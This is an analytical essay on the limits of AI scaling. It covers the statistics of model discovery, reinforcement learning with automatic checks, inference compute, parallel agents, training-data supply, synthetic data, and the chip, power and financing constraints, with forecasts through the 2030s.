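Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, tried to estimate how much a model can discover. They start from the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical method. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Many one-off sightings suggest that a lot is left to see. Similarly, $\hat\mu$, the share of training documents whose fact appears only once, estimates how much of the truth is missing from the data.

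Earlier work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this quantity to show that a well-calibrated model has to produce falsehoods at a certain rate. Calibrated here means that the model's probabilities match how common statements really are. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a frontier, a set of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling. Each has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. Leaving out terms that are small for large datasets, the expected share $d$ of a model's output that consists of new truths satisfies

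$$\alpha\,(1-\rho)\,(\hat\mu-\varepsilon)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\beta\,(\hat\mu+\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the calibration error and $\rho$ is the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, where almost everything is false.

Suppose a fifth of the training documents contain one-off facts and the model is perfectly calibrated. If frontier statements have between a 25% and a 50% chance of being true, and 60% of the model's new statements are not frontier statements, then between 2% and 10% of its output would be discoveries. Most of its other new statements would be false, but a model that never risked a falsehood would make no discoveries.

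The proof assumes that each document states one fact, that the training data contain no falsehoods, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Text from the internet violates at least the first two. Nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real science, so the formula can't yet predict how much a given model will discover.

The experiments test the more modest claim that more one-off facts lead to more discoveries. In one experiment, two open models learned to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. They trained on a database from November 2024, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. The researchers varied how many training examples came from a combination of elements that occurred only once. The models found more of the later materials when they trained on more of these examples. The trend was the same when the models had to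 find the edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity. Longer reasoning raised the scores but didn't change the trend, which also held when the number of different element combinations stayed fixed. The trend disappeared when the models went through the same examples three or five times, which made them less well calibrated, as the theory predicts.

These tests count a "discovery" only when it exactly matches an answer that people had already recorded, so they couldn't have detected a model that went beyond human knowledge. The formula doesn't imply a human ceiling, since it has no term for the ability of the people who wrote the training text. It also describes a model's output before anyone checks it. If one statement in fifty is a new truth and a proof checker or an experiment can identify it, a model can make as many discoveries as there is time and money to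 check. Training by reward uses such checks to reinforce what works, without imitating anyone. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that while they were working on the paper, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. But the leading models of 2026 have had a great deal of training by reward, so a result like this doesn't show what imitation alone could have achieved.

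## Scaling reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

Reinforcement learning (RL) with automatic checks trains a model on its own successes, so the model can find solutions nobody has written down. This gives developers another way to turn computing power into ability when more pretraining yields smaller gains. It counts as scaling on the middle reading of the scaling-alone claim. How far it can go depends on how much each further unit of computation improves performance, and on whether RL gives a model new abilities or only brings out the ones it had.

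### How a model learns from one problem

Suppose a training problem asks how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The training set includes the answer, 400, but no solution. Training then goes like this:

1. The model writes, say, 16 attempts. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program finds the final answer in each attempt and compares it with 400. As *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
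3. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the group.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse ones less likely.

For step 3, most developers use a version of this formula, which *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) sets out:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

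Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $G$ is the number of attempts. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so a solution that reaches the correct answer after a pointless detour reinforces the detour too. Over many thousands of problems, the habits that tend to lead to correct answers become more common. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, received one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) notes that nobody graded its reasoning. The model still learned to check its work and reconsider its mistakes.

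OpenAI announced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. It has since moved on to o3, GPT-5 and the GPT-6 models, and DeepSeek has moved on to DeepSeek-V4. Reasoning is now a setting that users can turn up or down on a general model, and few developers still sell it as a separate product.

### Thinking longer and trying again

A trained model can use extra computation in two ways, which Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call sequential and parallel. In sequential scaling, the model reasons for longer in one attempt, so it can notice an earlier mistake and go back. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, which then requires a way to choose among them.

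If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, ten independent attempts include at least one correct answer 40% of the time, and a hundred attempts do so 99.4% of the time. Repeated attempts are very useful for formal proofs, because a proof checker can identify a correct one. Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer. Like the chess models' vote, this can't remove a mistake that most attempts share.

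Game programs relied on computation at answer time long before language models did. Deep Blue examined over a hundred million chess positions per second, and AlphaGo Zero's network played far better when it searched ahead than when it chose moves without searching. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain that early language models were too weak for extra computation at answer time to be worthwhile, so it made more sense to improve the model than to generate more poor answers with it.

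Scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) takes its figures from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 percentage points in that range.

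A developer pays for training once but pays for computation at answer time with every question. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described a model that wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica. RL made such long reasoning productive. In one of Ord's examples, RL improved the answers somewhat at a fixed length, but most of the gain came from the model's new ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

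### How returns to RL scale

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to find out how RL scales. They trained models on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 others from the same collection. The share of correct attempts, $R$, followed an S-shaped curve in the compute $C$:

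$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. A model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and $B=1$ scores 24% at a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 56% at ten times that and just under 60% at a hundred times. The first two tenfold increases add 16 points each, and the third adds only 3.

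The curves predicted results well. In the longest run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. Unlike the power laws for pretraining loss, these curves level off well short of a perfect score.

But some changes raised the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and letting the model write more tokens also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the RL compute. Khatri and colleagues also scaled up training by repeating the same problems, so each curve shows how much one model can learn from one set of problems by one method, not the limit of RL as a whole.

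A ceiling is also hard to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, and the two fits were often almost identical. When the runs continued to step 350, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on programming flattened out as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics and less so for coding and planning.

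Ord's complaint is that scores rise too slowly with RL compute. On the o1 chart, a hundred times more RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, half the slope for inference compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows a similar rate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

Ord then compares RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. By earlier estimates, matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. It would take a million times more RL compute if RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does. RL would need a larger increase than pretraining partly because pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, whereas in RL the model may write thousands of tokens and learn only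 whether the final answer was right.

Even so, scaling RL has added little to total training compute, because RL started as a very small share of it. Khatri and colleagues report that the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of R1, took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of the pretraining compute adds about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025 and that its competitors were probably close. In his view, one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling", and later gains would have to come mostly from longer reasoning.

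The budget arithmetic is right, but the millionfold figure is much less certain. It multiplies two rough exchange rates, one of them taken mainly from one company's results on one contest, and it assumes that the method and the base model stay the same. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues show that improving either one increases the gain from the same RL compute.

In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly the pace since early 2024. This counts against the prediction that progress would slow in 2026 as RL took a larger share of the budget, which would be expected if the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 had come from RL when it still used little compute. It is weaker evidence against Ord's exchange rates, because better pretraining, better methods and longer reasoning could all have kept progress going, and the companies don't publish enough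 to separate their effects.

### Whether RL adds ability

If RL only brings out what the base model could already do, pretraining sets the limit and RL helps a model reach it. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

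A base model might have a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After RL, it might have an 80% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| After RL | 48% | 60% | 60% |

RL has made the model far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but the base model solves more problems when both are given 18 or more attempts at each.

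Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but their base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. Among 32-billion-parameter models on the Minerva test, the base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

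A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also gave high probability to the solutions that the RL-trained model wrote. They concluded that the base model limits what current RL can do. Distillation, which trains a model on the solutions of a stronger one, did add new abilities.

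Step 3 of the training procedure helps explain the result. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that problems just beyond a model's reach contribute nothing to its training, because every attempt at them fails. Training on the other problems makes the model's attempts more alike, and some rare solutions disappear.

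Other researchers replied that the RL runs had been too short. The ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the trained model found solution strategies its base model lacked.

Cai and colleagues tried to supply the missing signal. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran ordinary RL. Averaged over five models, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models, while RL without the teacher left it 0.5 points below. This shows that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the new ideas came at least partly from the teacher, so the result fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

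The newest results are mixed. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after RL with up to 1,024 attempts. They most often found the outcome Yue and colleagues had described, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, RL raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

They also had a language model sort solutions by strategy. After RL, the average number of strategies the model used per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same problem. In one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually did a much faster binary search. Sixteen attempts are too few to prove that the base model never uses a strategy, though, because one it uses 5% of the time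 would be missing from all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can widen coverage just by making rare strategies common, so even a higher pass@1024 doesn't show that a strategy is new. This makes the dispute much less important. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a sense the base model already contains every proof, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. The more useful question is whether the model would find it in a practical number of attempts.

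Gains on individual steps can also add up to an ability that looks new. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time, so it finds the whole solution about once in 100,000 attempts. If RL on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it finds the whole solution 59% of the time. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play by training on reward alone, but one side wins every game of Go, so it always had a success to learn from. A language model may fail every attempt at a hard theorem, so it needs a supply of problems at the right level.

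### Tasks without an automatic check

Mathematics and programming have gained most from RL because a program can check the results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that such a check gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing. Where no check exists, developers usually rely on RLHF, in which a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, supplies the reward. That model only approximates human judgment, so if it slightly overrates long, confident answers, RL will train the language model to produce them.

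Some developers have tried to get around the problem by making part of the task checkable, for example by testing whether a summary includes a required fact. Others have a language model grade answers against a written list of criteria. Others train a verifier to score each step of the reasoning, which gives the model more to learn from than a single score at the end. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that trained verifiers are expensive and often overfit, judging familiar examples well but new ones badly.

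Skill at mathematics carries over unreliably to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

This is a difficulty for the claim that scaling alone will produce superhuman general AI, because such a system has to be good at nearly all cognitive tasks, including those where experts disagree about what a good answer is. But the set of checkable tasks can grow. For example, a computer can now check a proof written in Lean without a human referee.

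### Running many copies

Developers can also run thousands of copies of a model in parallel as agents that divide up a problem and exchange results. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean. An internal system produced the proof, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The run took 88 hours and used 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is about a hundred years of work for a single agent.

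Some argue that human-level systems could be superhuman as a group, because anyone who can train a large model can also run many copies of it. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. The compute for pretraining on 15 trillion tokens could therefore produce about 45 trillion instead, enough for about 29,000 copies to write 50 tokens a second for a year. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* adds that the more compute a model takes to train, the more copies the same compute can run.

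Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps rising tenfold a year, it will grow by a factor of 10 billion in a decade. That would be enough to run 10 billion copies of a model for every one that runs today, which is more than the number of people alive. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of a fixed amount of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs \$1 billion now would cost just under \$1,000 in ten years.

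Copies of a model may also cooperate better than people do. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that because the copies have identical parameters, an improvement to one can go to all, and each can understand what the others write. A commenter doubted both points. On the first, the commenter argued that training a model on one specialty slightly harms its other skills, so nobody can simply merge a million specialists. On the second, the commenter noted that people sometimes can't understand code they wrote the night before.

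The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, makes the most detailed case against expecting much from adding more agents. In the experiments Naam reviews, more agents finish many problems sooner, but they do much less to help the group solve harder problems, and that gain shrinks quickly or even stops. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Naam also cites OpenAI figures showing that tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, as a sign that extra activity produces few extra results. That gap may be due more to a shortage of chips for experiments than to the agents.

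Ord has estimated how much efficiency is lost when agents work in parallel. Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that a group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well, but finished in half the time. In general, multiplying the number of agents by ten achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If this held for 10,000 agents, which nobody has shown, they would achieve as much as one agent with roughly 80 to 600 times the tokens. A single agent would need between ten months and six years to match 88 hours of their work.

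Some work can't be split up. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that the speed of research depends on how much effort people or machines can use at once, as well as on the total available.

Naam's distinction between speed and ability is useful but not sharp, because a group that does six years of work in four days can try things nobody would otherwise attempt. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* suggests there may also be thresholds, where a \$100,000 query solves an open research problem that no number of \$100 queries would. The Navier–Stokes proof could be an example. Testing this would require giving the same model the same problem with 100 agents, or with one agent and much more time.

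Naam accepts that the data are thin and may change. The estimates also apply to copies of current models. The editor of the blog Noahpinion wrote in his introduction to the essay that he wasn't sure how much the argument mattered while the underlying models, "swarm or no swarm", kept improving so quickly.

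## Whether data, chips, power and money allow further scaling

Larger pretraining runs, longer RL and teams of agents all need more computing power, and pretraining also needs more text. Scaling could end because extra text and computing power stop making models better, or because developers can't get more of them even though more would help. People sometimes mistake evidence of a shortage for evidence that scaling has stopped working. If text ran out in 2028 and progress slowed, for example, we still wouldn't know what ten times as much text could have done.

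### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study they revised in 2024, estimated the amount of public text written by people. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly

$$\frac{(2.5\times10^{11})\times 7000}{4}\approx 4.4\times10^{14}\ \text{tokens}.$$

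Their own central estimate, which also accounts for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is of low quality. The researchers judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without losing much performance, but that training on the good part repeatedly could have the effect of up to five times as much text. The two adjustments nearly cancel out and leave the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. In 2024 the largest known training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, training a single model would use the whole stock in about 2028, with a probable range of 2026 to 2032.

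The training sets disclosed since then are smaller than this trend implies. Growth from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would have reached 86 trillion in 2026, but DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion and the largest K2-Horizon model on 15 trillion. Growing from 33 trillion to 400 trillion would take almost three more years at the old rate, which moves the date to about 2029. The leading American companies don't publish the size of their training sets and may be closer to the limit.

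Social networks and messaging apps may hold another two quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using them would delay the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half, and it would seriously violate people's privacy. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

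### Reading the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured in 2023 how much a model gains from reading the same text several times. In the formula they fitted, $U$ tokens of text that the model reads once and then rereads $R$ times are worth

$$D' = U\left[1+15.4\left(1-e^{-R/15.4}\right)\right]$$

tokens of new text. Four readings are worth about 3.7 times the original text, so the first few repeats are almost as good as new text. Sixteen readings are worth about 10.6 times as much, and no number of readings is worth more than about 16 times. Villalobos and colleagues assumed a maximum of five because developers seldom repeat their data more than a few times.

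Later work suggests that developers can get more out of limited text if they have computing power to spare. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford looked for the best way to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. With ordinary methods, the model eventually memorized its training text and got worse at predicting new text. The researchers countered this by making weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training, about 30 times as strong as usual. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Together, these changes matched what the standard method would achieve with about five times as much text. However, the experiments used only 200 million tokens, and nobody has published a test of the method at the scale of a leading model.

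### Text written by models

Language models can also write training text, and far more of it than people can. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024. The danger is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. When each model trains on the previous one's output, each new model's output becomes more uniform and less realistic.

Suppose one web page in a thousand mentions a rare bird, and a model learns to mention it at the same rate. If the next model trains on 1,000 pages written by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird, in which case no later model in the chain can learn about it. Rare subjects gradually disappear this way, while common ones survive. Each model also reproduces its predecessor's mistakes and adds some of its own.

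If developers keep the original pages in the training set, the bird can't disappear. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 how much difference this makes in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If the first model has error $E_1$ and each generation's data replaces the last, the error after $n$ generations is $nE_1$. If each generation's data is added to everything before it, the error is at most

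$$E_1\left(1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1\approx1.64\,E_1.$$

So after 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original in one case and less than 1.64 times in the other. Developers are closer to the second case, because they can keep the human text they have already collected. Keeping that text prevents the damage but doesn't make the synthetic text useful.

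Checking can make synthetic data useful. Suppose a model solves a fifth of a set of programming problems. If the next model trains on all the attempts, four fifths of its examples are wrong, but if a program tests the attempts and keeps only those that pass, nearly all the examples are right. The tests add information the first model lacked about which attempts worked. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve olympiad geometry problems entirely from synthetic data of this kind. Checking doesn't keep the data varied, however, because most of the passing solutions come from problems the model already solves easily. Villalobos and colleagues were also unsure whether synthetic data would help as much with ordinary language, which is harder to check, as with mathematics and code.

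Developers now use synthetic data on a large scale. K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens didn't cause model collapse, but that doesn't show how the models would compare with ones trained on 10 trillion more tokens of good human writing.

A shortage of text is mainly a problem for the narrow reading of the scaling-alone claim. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the data limit fairly smoothly by training models on the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world.

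### Chips and electricity

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run Epoch knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, or 24 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Larger runs may exist, because most developers no longer publish enough information to estimate their training compute.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. The leading companies have grown faster than the supply by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's computing power tripled. If two companies with 20%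 of the total kept growing a third faster than the rest of the industry, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than chip production.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes the limit on AI chip production in 2025 to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. Training also competes for the finished chips with running models for users. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

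Electricity is the other physical limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. In March 2025 the largest, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. The record for a single site has grown faster since mid-2024, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that rate continued from Colossus's 300 megawatts, the largest site would reach 5 gigawatts in mid-2028.

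The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much slower growth overall. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, published in April 2026, projects that data centers will use twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, and that those focused on AI will use three times as much. The IEA's November outlook, as reported by Asianet Newsable, puts the 2030 total for data centers at 1,000 terawatt-hours. That is only about 3% of the 33,600 terawatt-hours the IEA expects the whole world to use, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The difficulty is delivering that much power to a few places quickly. The November outlook lists slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as obstacles.

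The IEA's electricity projection doesn't fit with the growth in chips. If AI data centers use three times as much electricity in 2030 and chip efficiency grows 1.28-fold a year, as it did from 2010 to 2024, total AI computing power grows about tenfold in five years. If computing power instead grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases almost a hundredfold over the same period. Either chip installation slows sharply before 2030, or AI uses far more electricity than the IEA expects.

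### How a 2024 forecast has held up

In August 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the compute used in training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, estimating how large a run each limit would allow. It concluded that a run of about $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be possible by then. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

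| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | $2\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{30}$ | Companies have added power faster than the study assumed |
| Chips | $10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$ | Output is growing quickly, but memory and packaging are scarce |
| Data | $6\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ | Published training sets are still far below the stock of text |
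| Latency | $3\times10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ | No known run is close |

The latency limit exists because training steps have to happen in order, and signals take time to pass through the network and between chips. Processing more text in each step helps only up to a point, so extra chips eventually stop making a run faster.

Training runs stayed on the study's trend for at least the first year. At fourfold growth a year from GPT-4, the largest run in July 2025 should have been about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, which is what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Reaching $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take threefold growth a year from there. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman discussed a slowdown to between 2.5-fold and threefold growth a year, which would give a run of $8\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP by then. The forecast is still plausible but leaves little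 room for delay.

The study predicted that power would run short first. At the end of 2023, all the AI data centers in North America had a combined capacity of about 3 gigawatts. Two years later, OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts and expected more than 10 in 2027. By the study's guess, the best-supplied company would be able to use about 8 gigawatts for a single training run by 2030. If OpenAI meets its target, it could use that much for one run about three years early.

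The study's power estimate relies on longer training runs, an assumption that now looks doubtful. The estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training used 27 megawatts for 72 days. A run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP would need 5,000 times as much computation. The estimate assumes that chips will become four times as efficient, that less precise arithmetic will double that efficiency, and that runs will last three times as long, so the run would need only about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. But Edelman expected companies to keep runs to between three and six months, because a company that waits can use better chips and algorithms, and a finished model still needs months of further work. If runs stayed at 72 days, the same training would take about 17 gigawatts. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so Epoch AI expects that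 this growth may slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips to compensate.

### What happens when spending can't keep growing

A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about \$38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, 6 gigawatts would cost nearly \$230 billion and 17 gigawatts almost \$650 billion. Companies are already spending on this scale. The IEA reports that five large technology companies invested over \$400 billion in 2025 and planned to invest 75% more in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that total investment in AI chips and data centers will approach \$1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

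In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Lenders have so far been willing to help fund AI construction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly \$50 billion of debt behind a construction program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than \$9 billion a year. It concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. However, most of the lenders have some protection because Broadcom and Google, which profit from the program, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stop. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports but asked for 8.5% on debt it doesn't support. If demand for AI fell, these suppliers would both lose sales and have to cover part of their customers' debts.

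A rough calculation shows how long the growth could last. Colossus cost \$7 billion in March 2025, and Pilz and colleagues found that the cost of the leading AI supercomputer doubled every year. World output was about \$115 trillion in 2025. If it grows 5% a year, including inflation, a single supercomputer will cost 1% of world output after $t$ years, where

$$7\times10^{9}\times2^{t}=0.01\times1.15\times10^{14}\times1.05^{t},\qquad t=\frac{\ln 164}{\ln(2/1.05)}\approx7.9.$$

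On this trend, the cost of the leading supercomputer would reach 1% of world output in early 2033. A training run that occupies the machine for four months of a four-year working life accounts for a twelfth of that cost, so a single run would reach 1% at the end of 2036. Faster growth would bring both dates forward. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's total spending on compute is tripling every year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. If the cost of the leading supercomputer tripled every year, it would reach 1% of world output in early 2030.

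The industry as a whole will probably come under strain before these dates, which apply to a single training run. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, they can keep scaling fourfold a year only if total investment more than doubles every year. Even if investment only doubled each year, from \$1 trillion in 2027, it would reach \$8 trillion in 2030, over 5% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. That is possible, but predictions that scaling will continue at current rates into the 2030s depend on it.

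If spending stops growing, progress slows but doesn't stop. Suppose companies have doubled their chip purchases every year and then hold them constant. Their stock of chips still grows by half in the first year and by a third in the second, even if the chips don't improve. In the longer run, growth depends on better chips and better algorithms. A hundredfold increase in effective compute would roughly halve the reducible loss. The table shows how long that increase would take, based on the growth factors that Genewein and colleagues estimate for hardware, investment and algorithms.

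| What continues | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Investment growth, better chips and better algorithms | 11-fold | 1.9 years |
| Better chips and better algorithms | 4.5-fold | 3.1 years |
| Better chips only | 1.5-fold | 11 years |

The middle row may be optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and a fixed budget would limit their experiments.

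## Forecasts of a plateau near GPT-4 and the measurements since

Several well-known people expected progress to stall long before money or electricity ran short. In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. Many people at OpenAI were convinced that GPT-5 would be much better than GPT-4. Gates doubted it but said he might be wrong. He had underestimated the pace of progress in 2022, when he challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an advanced high-school biology exam. He expected this to take two or three years, but it took a few months.

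The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already made a related case in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay published in Nautilus in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He argued that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that the measures that improved with scale didn't capture genuine comprehension. The essay didn't forecast a plateau at GPT-4 or any other specific level. For 2024, Marcus predicted seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. In April 2024 he wrote that LLMs were reaching "a point of diminishing returns".

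In November 2024 several news organizations reported that developers had the same worry. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Marcus began his response's headline with "CONFIRMED". But these reports were mostly about pretraining, while Gates had doubted that the next generation of models would be much better at all.

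### The evidence for a plateau

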